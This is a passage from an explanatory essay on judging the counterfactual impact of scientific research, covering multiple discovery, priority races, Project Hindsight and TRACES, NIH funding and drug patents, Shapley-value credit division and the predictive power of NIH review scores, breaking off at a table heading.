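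Counting only the time gained on one discovery can understate the gain if other discoveries depend on it. Suppose a discovery worth 100 a year arrives two years sooner, a gain of 200. If ten later discoveries, each also worth 100 a year, depended only on this one, they would arrive two years sooner as well, and the total gain would be 2,200. But if they also had to wait for something else, such as faster computers, they would arrive no sooner.

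The measure also fails when whoever comes first sets the direction for everyone else. In the 1920s, engineers chose a lead compound to stop petrol engines from knocking, although ethanol also worked. If ethanol had become the standard, drivers would have had smooth engines at about the same time, and generations of children would have breathed much less lead. An evaluator who asked only how much sooner drivers got a remedy for knocking would miss the difference in lead exposure, which mattered far more than the timing.

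### How often people make the same discovery

To estimate the time gained, an evaluator needs to know how likely it is that someone else would have made the discovery. The most obvious evidence is multiple discovery, in which people or teams independently find the same thing. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922. The sociologist Robert Merton had 264 by 1961, and Dean Simonton later found 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand. Merton thought discoveries become more or less inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated.

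These lists show that multiple discovery happens, but they don't include the total number of discoveries, so they can't show what share it accounts for. It is also hard to say what counts as the same discovery. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, critics attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about this, and social scientists have argued about the definition ever since.

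The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to answer that question. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, rivals would eventually reach the result first in about 2.5% of projects. The risk is small for any one project but adds up over a career, and 63% of the academics had been beaten to a result at least once.

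Studies of papers give broadly similar rates. Hill and Stein (2025) calculated in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, have about a 3% chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6% of new technical terms first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, but this figure is probably too high because some of the papers shared an author. The rate for patents seems to be far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, US patent officials decided only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. Clancy compares these with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012, because a decision usually takes a few years.

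Clancy then considers what would happen if a scientist dropped a project. If the chance that someone else published the same idea stayed at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody had published it after twenty years would be 54–67%. The table applies this reasoning to the discovery worth 100 a year for 50 years, on the assumption that the benefits start the year after a rival succeeds.

| Chance per year that someone else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Average years gained | Average value gained |
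| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | almost 0 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 10% | 12% | 9.9 | 995 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 28.7 | 2,870 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 48.8 | 4,880 |

The yearly chance that someone else would make a discovery matters a great deal, and it probably varies widely between ideas. More people look for discoveries that are obviously important. In structural biology, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy suggests that the yearly chance for an important idea might be 10% or so, and concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge are robust but the more minor ones are not. The discoveries most likely to be missed would be those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them.

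The rate may also change over time. A discovery could become easier as researchers fill in the knowledge around it, or less likely if they move on to other topics. This is hard to observe directly, because publication stops most people from trying to make the same discovery again.

Wars and political divisions are a rough test because they can keep researchers from reading each other's work. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike in each year of the war. If discoveries arrived in a fixed order, the two sides should have kept working on much the same things.

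Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematicians in Moscow around probability and related subjects. During the Cold War, Americans did much less work in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When he could finally ask a mathematician in the Soviet Union, he found that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

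Yet the end of this isolation did not obviously transform American mathematics, since the number of papers and their citations changed little. Clancy suggests this may be because the most important ideas crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or because mathematicians on both sides found them independently.

### Famous inventions

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, estimated what share of inventions had rival inventors. He started with about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions that changed history, and then looked for rivals to each. For 105 of them (55%), he found that more than one person had described a workable version, made a serious attempt or succeeded. For 72 (38%), more than one had succeeded or come close. Stainless steel, for example, was discovered by seven men in four countries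 who didn't know of one another. The rates varied little between types of invention and did not clearly change over time.

Potter's rates are much higher than Clancy's, probably because Potter included only famous inventions. Famous inventions could have higher rates both because important problems attract more inventors and because historians search harder for the rivals of famous inventors than for those of obscure ones. Potter thinks it would be hard to repeat the exercise for minor inventions, because nobody has written about most of them.

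Even when an invention had a second inventor, it might have taken much longer to arrive without the first. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device like the transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own. Potter includes this among the 105 because it suggests that someone else would have had the idea, although Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built a working version with the materials of his time. But other people may also have been working on some of the inventions without a known rival, and given up when they heard that someone had succeeded.

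The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, makes a stronger claim than these figures support. He writes that almost all significant new technologies were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often came from accidents or experimental errors. If 38% of a list of famous inventions had a second success or near-success, "almost all" is true only on a generous definition of invention. His remark about accidents is plausible, however, because an accident can lead to a discovery that nobody was looking for.

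### Does citation data show that breakthroughs are inevitable?

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton's claim on more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which compares how later authors cite a paper and how they cite the older works in its reference list:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite the new paper and at least one of its references, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 120, 20 and 60, then D is (120 − 20) / 200, or 0.5. A high score suggests that authors who once would have cited the older work now cite the new paper instead.

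Li and colleagues argue that this competition is mainly with the paper's most-cited reference, because that reference receives on average about 40% of all citations to works in the paper's reference list. They therefore treat a high-scoring paper as a replacement for its most-cited reference, and papers that replace the same reference as multiple discoveries. In 1953, for example, Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix and a paper by Franklin and Gosling both displaced Pauling and Corey's mistaken three-stranded model of DNA.

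Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with a score above 0.2 and at least 100 citations, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. Group sizes had a long tail, with a few groups much larger than the rest. Merton's model had predicted a Poisson distribution, which would result if every idea attracted discoverers independently and at the same average rate. Li and colleagues reject this part of his theory, but conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions.

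Two papers can displace the same source without making the same discovery, so a shared displaced source does not show that the discovery would have been made anyway. Li and colleagues compare displacement to light bulbs replacing candles. Gas lamps also replaced candles, but their invention does not show that someone else would have invented the light bulb. A shared reference also does not show that two papers appeared close together in time, or that the later authors were unaware of the earlier paper.

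The study's evidence that papers displace work on the same problem is that a high-scoring paper and its most-cited reference belong to the same field 62% of the time, compared with the 1.5% expected by chance. But the classification has only 292 fields, and a field as broad as molecular biology contains thousands of separate problems. The study also compares each paper with the work it displaced, but to support the claim about multiple discovery it would need to show that the papers in a group match one another.

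The index can also miss real multiple discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) point out in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that this can happen when one of two papers on the same discovery cites the other. Suppose 100 later papers cite both and ignore everything older. If neither of the two cites the other, each scores 1, the maximum. But if the first cites the second, all 100 later papers cite both the first paper and one of its references, so the first paper's score drops to −1, the minimum. Kim and colleagues examined the ten landmark papers whose scores differed most between the index and their own measure, and found that every one was part of a simultaneous discovery or of a single discovery that its authors had published in two papers.

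The DNA case shows that the method can find real multiple discoveries. But a study that starts from breakthroughs that happened cannot show how many possible breakthroughs nobody has made. Even under Merton's model, some would remain undiscovered. If each idea had one discoverer on average, 37% would have none, and only 42% of the discovered ideas would have more than one.

### Leading the parade

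In *Leading The Parade*, the researcher John Wentworth compares many famous scientists to the person at the front of a parade. He suggests that if the leader wandered down a side street, the marchers would be briefly confused and then continue along the planned route. He argues that fame in science is a very poor proxy for counterfactual impact, because it goes to whoever makes a discovery first, even if someone else would have made it soon afterwards.

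His main example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed independently. Mathematicians would therefore have had it at around the same time even if one of the two had never worked on it. Yet both are among the most famous mathematicians in history.

Wentworth contrasts this with information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 with theorems about how much information a channel can carry. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the groundwork about 20 years earlier, and as far as Wentworth knows, nobody made significant progress towards the core ideas in between. He also sees no new tool, data or demand that would explain why the theory arrived when it did. He concludes that without Shannon it would probably have taken decades longer.

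The two cases illustrate the kinds of evidence Wentworth recommends. One is simultaneous discovery, which suggests that the discoverers were replaceable. Another is the gap between a discovery and the ideas, tools and data it needed. If a discovery comes soon after a new instrument, many people could probably have made it, whereas a long gap suggests that it was harder to see. Wentworth would like someone to estimate this gap for a long list of discoveries and sort the list by it. When he asked GPT-4, a language model, it classified almost every discovery as replaceable and usually gave the same generic argument.

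A long gap before anyone else makes a discovery is weaker evidence of a low yearly chance of discovery than it looks. At a 10% chance per year, one of the rates in the earlier table, there is a 12% chance that others will not make the discovery within 20 years. At 2.5% per year, also in the table, that chance is 60%. A 20-year gap therefore favours the lower rate by only about 5 to 1.

But then Shannon succeeded. If he was just the first to succeed among many capable people, a success in year 21 is four times as likely at the faster rate, and the evidence as a whole favours the slower rate by only about 1.2 to 1. The gap is strong evidence only if Shannon was very different from everyone else who might have worked on the problem, and that is the very thing an evaluator wants to find out. (Alan Turing had used a logarithmic unit for the weight of evidence in his wartime codebreaking, but this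 was only a small part of what Shannon achieved.)

Wentworth reasons that if two people discovered calculus at about the same time, others were probably close. This argument has a weakness too, because very few people may have been capable of the discovery. Suppose only five people alive had the training, talent and interest to develop calculus. Two of them could succeed within a few years of each other while the other three never did. Losing Newton alone would have made little difference because Leibniz was there, but losing both might have delayed calculus by decades.

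A lack of rivals is not enough to establish a discovery's impact either, as Gregor Mendel's case shows. He published his laws of inheritance in 1866 after years of breeding peas. His experiments needed little more than a garden and some arithmetic, so someone could have done them centuries earlier, and no one else found the laws for more than 30 years after he published. By Wentworth's tests, the discovery seems to have depended heavily on him.

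Most biologists ignored Mendel's paper on inheritance until 1900, when other botanists reached similar results and recognised that he had been first. Although he was more than three decades ahead of them, genetics would probably have begun at about the same time without him, so his lead may have saved almost no time for anyone who used his laws. An evaluator therefore needs to know when people began to use a discovery as well as when someone first made it.

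### How much credit goes to whoever is first

Hill and Stein studied structural biologists to measure the reward for being first. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public database, before they publish a paper about it. The database keeps the structure hidden until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them had released it. These races involved about 5% of all projects between 1999 and 2017.

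Since the losing team had already finished its work, the winner usually brought the discovery forward by no more than a few months. The losers' papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners', or 44% of the two papers' combined total (0.79 / 1.79). They were also 24% less likely to be among the most-cited tenth of papers from their year. Much of the difference came from where the papers were published, because editors and reviewers prefer new findings. Among papers in the same journal, the losers' received only 4% fewer citations.

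These results support part of Wentworth's argument. Both teams were replaceable, yet both received many citations, so citations are a poor guide to counterfactual impact here. But the extra reward for being first was moderate, and reputation also mattered. A well-known laboratory received 65% of the citations when it beat a little-known one, while a little-known laboratory received only 46% when it beat a well-known one.

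Losing a race can also affect a scientist's later career. The later work of scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations than the winners', and the gap was 34% for novices. Hill and Stein checked for differences between the teams and found race results hard to predict, so much of this gap probably reflects luck in timing, though some could come from unmeasured differences between the teams.

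Scientists seem to overestimate the stakes of these races. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27%, about nine times the true rate. The biologists also expected the loser of a race to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that competition leads scientists to rush and produce lower-quality work. A race like this might therefore make a structure available a few months sooner but leave other researchers with a worse version of it.

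The reward for being first may be larger or smaller in other fields. A protein's shape has one right answer, so a second paper is less useful than it would be on a more open question, although it does confirm the first. The reward for coming first rather than second is much larger for inventions because, as INSEAD Knowledge notes, patent law gives the rights to only one team, while scientists can share the credit for a discovery. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray in 1876, and most people today have never heard of Gray.

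### When a leading scientist dies

Sudden deaths also provide evidence about who is replaceable, because they usually have nothing to do with how a scientist's research was going. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* cites earlier findings that when an eminent scientist dies unexpectedly, their collaborators' productivity drops by 5–8%. The study itself looked at whom collaborators worked with after such a death. It compared them with the collaborators of eminent scientists who were still active and found that the death made no difference to how their networks developed.

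Most of the collaborators' work evidently continued, but an evaluator cannot tell from this how much their field lost. The eminent scientist's own future discoveries might have been worth far more than the 5–8% of output that the collaborators lost. Or newcomers might have made the same discoveries soon afterwards, so that the field lost only a little time. Newcomers might also have taken the field in a direction the scientist would have opposed. To tell these possibilities apart, an evaluator has to follow the whole field, including people who never worked with the scientist who died, and compare it with similar fields whose leading scientists lived.

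## Tracing an achievement to its sources and dividing the credit

Even when nobody else would have made a discovery, the scientist behind it rarely worked alone. The bacteria team relied on chemists who had learned how to extract compounds from soil, engineers who had built its instruments, and a funder willing to pay. An evaluator who wants to know what kinds of research produce useful results has to trace the compound back to these sources and decide how much credit each deserves. In the 1960s, two American government agencies traced successful technologies back in this way and reached opposite conclusions about basic research, which scientists do to understand something rather than to solve a practical problem.

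### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The US Department of Defense studied 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft, to find out whether its spending on research had produced better weapons. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is the study's final report. The organisers tried to cover the main categories of weapon and, where possible, picked systems with a comparable predecessor. They did not favour systems they expected to contain a lot of new technology.

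Teams of scientists and engineers examined each system for anything its predecessor had not used. They asked the people who had used each advance where they got it, then interviewed that source, and so on back to the originator. They counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work of testing it, and included only those since 1945. With about three months for each system, the teams documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found.

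"Project Hindsight", a 1967 article by Sherwin and Isenson in *Science*, summarised the project's findings. Nearly 95% of the events were responses to a recognised defence need. Only 0.3%, about two of the 710, came from undirected science, meaning research that aimed to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

This was unwelcome news for the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, so it commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) charted the major research and development events that led to each of five innovations: the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials once common in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping molecules in a frozen gas to study them). The researchers classed each event as non-mission research, mission-oriented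 research, or development and application. About 70% were non-mission research.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 20 military systems, most with an older equivalent | Five civilian innovations |
| Period | From 1945 | From as early as the 1850s until the innovation appeared |
| What counted as an event | A new idea and the work of testing it, if the older system had not used it | A major step in research or development that led to the innovation |
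| Share from basic research | 0.3% ("undirected") | About 70% ("non-mission") |

### Why the two studies disagreed

Part of the difference comes from the period each study covered. According to the Hindsight report, basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. But developers finished the HOUND DOG missile in 1959, only 14 years after the earliest date the teams would accept, so research that took 20 years to be used could not appear in its history.

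The TRACES data show roughly how much the period matters. About 70% of the non-mission events had happened 20 years before the innovations appeared. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, so a 20-year window would keep only 21 of them. If it kept all 30 of the other events, the non-mission share would fall from 70% to 41% (21 / 51), the lowest possible share for that window. A ten-year window would keep about 15% of the non-mission events, and their share would be at least 26%. A short window can therefore explain a large part of the gap, but it cannot bring the share close to 0.3%.

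The choice of cases probably explains some of the remaining difference between Hindsight and TRACES. Hindsight's teams counted only what had changed since the previous system, so they left out any science that the old and new missiles both used. TRACES started from new kinds of product, so it included the underlying science. Its chart for ferrites, for example, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895.

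The studies also traced events up to different points. TRACES ended each chart when the innovation appeared, so it left out the engineering that usually follows. Hindsight included work done while a weapon was in development, and about 60% of its events for the Minuteman II missile took place after development had started.

TRACES and Hindsight also categorised research differently. In TRACES, research was non-mission if its motive was scientific understanding without special regard for an application. Hindsight called research undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. Suppose a missile programme funded a university chemist who studied how solid fuels burn because the question fascinated her. TRACES could have counted her work as non-mission, while Hindsight would probably have counted it as directed.

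Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not call into question the value of basic research over 50 years or more, and that such research seemed to enter technology mainly through textbooks, handbooks and university courses. The final report adds that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. The two studies are compatible on this point, since Hindsight's teams would have found no event to record if an engineer had learned wave mechanics as a student.

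Neither set of percentages measures how much value basic research added, because both studies gave every event equal weight. The transistor would count the same as a small improvement to a torpedo. Because of survivorship bias, neither study can show how much basic research led nowhere.

### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps carried out a similar exercise for medicine in 1976. They took ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease and identified the earlier articles that had been essential to them. They reported that 62% of the key articles came from basic research, and that 41% were not clinically oriented when the work was done.

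They defined basic research broadly. If 62% of the articles were basic and 59% were clinically oriented, at least 21% must have been both. A study of how oxygen moves through the lungs of sick patients, for example, might count as both. The 62% therefore includes research that had a medical purpose.

Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reports that Comroe and Dripps's result was widely taken as a justification for funding laboratory research. In the UK, the research councils' annual spending on basic research rose from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99, and from 42% to 61% of civil research and development. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, give these figures but say it would be hard to hold Comroe and Dripps directly responsible for the change.

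Richard Smith had already criticised the study as unscientific in *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987) and called for bigger and better studies. Grant and colleagues therefore tried to repeat the method on the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the original study, as its authors had described it, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

Grant and colleagues then developed their own method. They surveyed experts to identify five of the most important advances in newborn care, and used publication databases to find the research behind them. Between 2% and 21% of this research was basic, after a time lag of about 17 years. This is far below 62%, but the two studies covered different branches of medicine and found their articles in different ways, so the lower figure does not show the correct share for hearts and lungs. Grant and colleagues also warn against reading too much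 into it. Their failure to repeat the original method is the more important result, because a percentage that other researchers cannot reproduce is a weak basis for a national budget.

### Starting from the grants

A study can also start with grants and trace what came of them. Project Retrosight, led by RAND's European branch, looked back after 15 to 20 years at 29 grants for research on heart disease and stroke in Australia, Canada and the UK. It included grants whether or not they had succeeded. It found that a minority of projects accounted for most of the economic impact, and it found no correlation between how much a project had added to academic knowledge and its wider impact.

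A study that worked backward from successes could not have produced the second finding, because it would have left out the projects with many papers and no wider effect. But following a small number of grants forward can easily miss rare hits. If one grant in a hundred leads to a hit, a sample of 29 has about a 75% chance (0.99^29) of containing none. Following grants for 20 years also misses slow effects, as Hindsight did.

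The case studies for the UK's Research Excellence Framework start with a benefit and trace it back to the research behind it. Universities choose which cases to submit, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often research succeeds. Their benefits are also hard to add up. Suppose two universities each supplied research that was necessary for a screening test that saves 1,000 lives. Each can truthfully claim all 1,000, so adding up their case studies would give 2,000.

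### Drugs and a smaller NIH

In 2025, Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat traced drugs back to particular grants to study what would have happened to drug development if the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had spent 40% less. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they used peer review scores to work out which grants the NIH would have cut between 1980 and 2007. They assumed it would have cut the grants with the worst scores, which they call "at-risk".

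They then looked for these grants in the patents of 557 small-molecule drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. Patients often take such drugs as pills. The counts below come from MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* and the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

| Link between the drug and NIH funding | Any NIH grant | At-risk grant |
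| --- | --- | --- |
| A patent points directly to NIH funding | 40 drugs (7.1%) | 14 drugs (2.5%) |
| A patent cites at least one paper that NIH funding supported | 331 drugs (59.4%) | 286 drugs (51.4%) |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to at-risk research | | 65 drugs (11.7%) |

The at-risk grants are connected to 2.5% or 51.4% of the drugs, depending on how a link is defined. Estimates from other studies of NIH funding differ even more. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* connects the NIH to 386 of the 387 drugs approved between 2010 and 2019, because it counts any research on the drug or its biological target. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* counts only drugs with an NIH-funded patent that might keep competitors out of the market, and finds 10.9%.

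Of the 331 drugs with an indirect link to the NIH, 286, or 86%, have a link to the at-risk grants. A share this high would be likely even if the at-risk grants were no more important than any others. Suppose a drug's patents cite four NIH-supported papers, and each paper has a 40% chance of having been supported by an at-risk grant. The chance that at least one of them was is then 1 − 0.6^4, or 87%. By the same calculation, the other 60% of grants would have a link to 97% of such drugs. The 51.4% figure may therefore depend heavily on how many papers patents cite.

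### Citations as evidence of influence

People cite earlier work for different reasons. Some citations acknowledge an idea the new work needed, while others give background, criticise a rival, or are copied from an earlier paper. A patent applicant may also cite research to show how the invention differs from it. *The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding*, which used patents to connect NIH grants with treatments under development, concedes that some of the patents may have been tangential or even unrelated to those treatments.

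Azoulay and colleagues make the same point about their own results, warning in a quote published by MIT News that a citation does not necessarily mean the drug "could never have been developed in its absence". They introduced the 25% threshold for this reason. The Good Science Project uses it to conclude that about 12% of drugs "seem to depend substantially" on grants that the NIH would have cut. That goes further than the evidence, because a patent with four citations would pass the threshold if one was to an at-risk paper the inventors had barely used.

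Even if a drug depended on a finding, it might have been developed without the grant, because another funder could have paid for the work or another laboratory could have made the same discovery soon afterwards. Suppose that for each of the 286 drugs there was a 20% chance that the developers needed the at-risk research and, if they did, a 30% chance that nobody else would have done it in time. Then only about 17 of the drugs, or 6%, would have been lost or badly delayed without the grants. These probabilities are invented, and the real ones cannot be estimated from patents.

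Counting citations can also make research look less influential than it was. Engineers seldom cite the textbook that taught them mechanics, and patents seldom cite the whole history of an idea. For example, the Good Science Project notes that the patents for the first CRISPR-based treatment for sickle cell disease do not cite Francisco Mojica's research from the early 1990s, which led to the gene-editing method. According to the same article, more than 90% of the patents in the main US register of drug patents do not acknowledge government funding, although laboratory managers say in surveys that public research informs more than 40% of industrial projects.

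The NIH study also leaves out vaccines, gene therapies, medical devices, grants made after 2007, and scientists who would have abandoned research if the NIH had been smaller. The true effect of a 40% cut could be larger or smaller than the counts suggest. The evidence is better for some individual drugs, such as Gleevec, which attacks the protein that causes one type of leukaemia. NIH-supported research helped scientists learn how to target that protein.

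### Why the credits need not add up

If an evaluator knew exactly what would have happened without each contributor, she could calculate everyone's counterfactual impact. She would still have trouble dividing the credit, because the individual impacts need not add up to the total.

Suppose the wheat compound was worth $200 million, and farmers could only get it because the bacteria team discovered it and a manufacturer found a cheap way to make it. If neither could have been replaced, removing either one would have reduced the value to zero. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of $200 million, which adds up to $400 million. Now suppose that two teams had discovered the compound independently and either discovery would have been enough. Removing one team changes nothing, so each team has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though removing both would cost farmers $200 million.

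Each of these figures is correct about what would have happened if one contributor had been missing and everyone else had stayed, but adding them together leads to mistakes. A government that totalled the counterfactual claims of all its grant holders could count one harvest several times and another not at all.

Hindsight's organisers had hoped to calculate the return on each investment in research, but the final report says that they had not done so. Weapons improved because many advances worked together, so the combined value was more than the sum of the separate improvements. More than 80% of the events had also found a use in more than one weapon system, so their costs had to be divided among those systems as well.

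### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint gain. If contributors join a project one at a time, each can be credited with the value she adds to what the earlier arrivals could have achieved. This credit depends on the order in which they join, so the calculation is repeated for every possible order, and each contributor's Shapley value is her average credit across all of them.

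Suppose a project is worth 1 and needs a funder and one researcher. Two researchers, Lena and Omar, could do the work equally well. The funder, Lena and Omar can join in six different orders, and the project gains its full value as soon as the funder and at least one researcher have joined.

| Order of arrival | Who adds the value of 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Funder, Lena, Omar | Lena |
| Funder, Omar, Lena | Omar |
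| Lena, funder, Omar | Funder |
| Omar, funder, Lena | Funder |
| Lena, Omar, funder | Funder |
| Omar, Lena, funder | Funder |

The funder adds the value in four of the six orders and each researcher does so in one, so the funder's Shapley value is 2/3 and each researcher's is 1/6. The funder's counterfactual impact is 1 and each researcher's is 0, because the project needs the funder but only one of Lena and Omar. The counterfactual impacts happen to add up to the total here, but they give the researchers no credit for work that somebody had to do.

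The funder's share of the credit depends on how scarce researchers are. With only one researcher, the two split it equally. With n interchangeable researchers, the funder gets n / (n + 1), which is 75% for three researchers and 87.5% for seven.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people who want to do good should use the Shapley value instead of counterfactual impact. He points out that it is the only rule for dividing credit that has all four of the following attractive properties. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. If a project has two separate parts, a contributor's credit for the whole is the sum of her credit for each part.

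The Shapley value also assigns the same credit whichever contribution came first, so arriving last brings no advantage. Suppose a government builds clinics that few parents use, and a charity then sends reminders that persuade more of them to have their children vaccinated. A measure that depended on order could give the charity all the credit for the extra vaccinations because the clinics were already there. It could similarly credit a drug company with a whole treatment because the company completed the final step.

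Sempere's main argument is that people can make worse choices by comparing counterfactual impact than by comparing Shapley values. Suppose twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100, which fails if anyone is missing, or work separately on projects worth 10 each. Each person's counterfactual impact is 100 in the joint project and 10 alone, so people who compared counterfactual impact would all join. But the separate projects would produce 200 in total. The Shapley value of joining is only 5, so people who compared Shapley values would work separately.

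### Problems with using Shapley values

To use Shapley values for real research, an evaluator would have to decide who counts as a contributor. Sempere gives an example in which a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations in an Indian state. If the evaluator counts the government as one contributor, the charity's share is half, or 250,000. If the evaluator counts ten government agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to one eleventh, or about 45,000. The charity's cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, although it has done the same work. A research institute could increase its own share in the same way by persuading evaluators to count a partner university as one contributor instead of ten laboratories.

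The calculation also needs a value for every possible combination of contributors. Three contributors have eight combinations, including the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. Hindsight's teams found 100 to 150 contributions since 1945 for most of the weapons they studied. A hundred contributions have about 10^30 combinations, and historians would struggle to say what would have happened in a single one. Computers can estimate the average from a sample of combinations, but someone still has to supply a value for each combination in the sample.

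The results may also be far from what people mean by credit. If the funder hires Lena but not Omar, Omar still gets a Shapley value of 1/6, the same as Lena, because he could have done the work. That may be a fair measure of his bargaining power, but few prize committees would want to honour him when he did none of the work.

A more basic objection is that even a fair division of credit does not show what someone should do next. Suppose nineteen of the twenty people have already committed to the large project and cannot leave. The last person would add 100 by joining them and 10 by working alone. She should clearly join, but her Shapley value is 5 if she joins and 10 if she works alone. If she chose the option with the higher Shapley value, she would add 10 instead of 100. Sempere's advice therefore fails once the others have committed, though it works when all twenty can still choose together.

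A defender of the Shapley value could reply that the nineteen should be left out of this calculation because they have no decision left to make. That gives the right answer. But, as Sempere notes, the Shapley value with only one contributor equals the counterfactual impact, so the defender is in effect using counterfactual impact.

In another of his examples, saving a life takes four contributors: a charity, a researcher who recommends it, a philosopher who makes giving popular, and a donor with $5,000. If all four are necessary, the donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life, so saving a whole life appears to cost $20,000. Sempere defends this figure by arguing that saving another life would mean repeating all four steps, at $5,000 each. That is true only if every step has to be paid for again, but a philosopher's book can persuade a second donor at almost no extra cost.

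Research funders often face this situation, because much of the work behind a new project is already finished. Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on either the final trial of a drug, which would bring a benefit of $30 million, or a separate project, which would bring $20 million without help from anyone else. The trial would add $10 million more than the separate project. Ranking the two by the funder's Shapley value would favor the separate project, because the drug also depended on an earlier discovery, which reduces the funder's value for the trial to $15 million. The scientists who made that discovery may deserve half the credit for the drug, but their work is done whichever project the funder chooses.

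## How well research can be judged before the results

The funder choosing between the drug trial and the separate project knew what each would be worth. Real funders rely on reviewers' estimates, and judging a decision by what was known when it was made helps only if those estimates are better than guesses. If nobody could tell good proposals from bad ones in advance, there would be no basis for rating one choice between them above another.

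### Review scores at the NIH

The NIH gives each grant application a percentile score, where 0 is the best and 100 the worst, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out. In 2015 two economists compared the scores of 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers and patents that followed. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution to separate the reviewers' judgement of the proposal from the applicant's reputation. A score about ten points worse went with 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%. The reviewers seemed to have noticed something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

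Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant came from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations at all.

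These findings are compatible, because an average difference can be large even when it explains little of the variation. In Fang and colleagues' own analysis, each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations. A grant with a score of 5 would therefore receive 96 more citations on average than one with a score of 15, which is a lot when the average grant in the full data received 291. But the standard deviation of citations was about 600, and the standard deviation of scores was only 5.6, so the share of variation that scores explain is

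(9.6 × 5.6 / 600)² ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%

An agency that awards thousands of grants could gain many citations by following the scores, but anyone who used the scores to predict how a single grant would turn out would often be wrong.

Fang and colleagues also suspected that part of the original relationship was unrelated to the reviewers' insight. Citations per paper have risen over the decades while the NIH has become more selective, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. The economists had dealt with this by comparing grants from the same year. A more serious problem is that when the NIH makes an exception for an application with a poor score, it often funds the project late in the year and cuts its budget, which could make the project less productive whatever its merits.

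### When the low scorers are missing

Neither analysis included rejected applications, because nobody knows what those applicants would have produced with the money. This leads to restriction of range, in which scores look less informative than they are because the analysis covers only a narrow band of them.

Suppose reviewers rank 500 proposals, and the table shows how many in each group would succeed if a funder paid for them.

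| Reviewers' ranking | Would succeed if funded |
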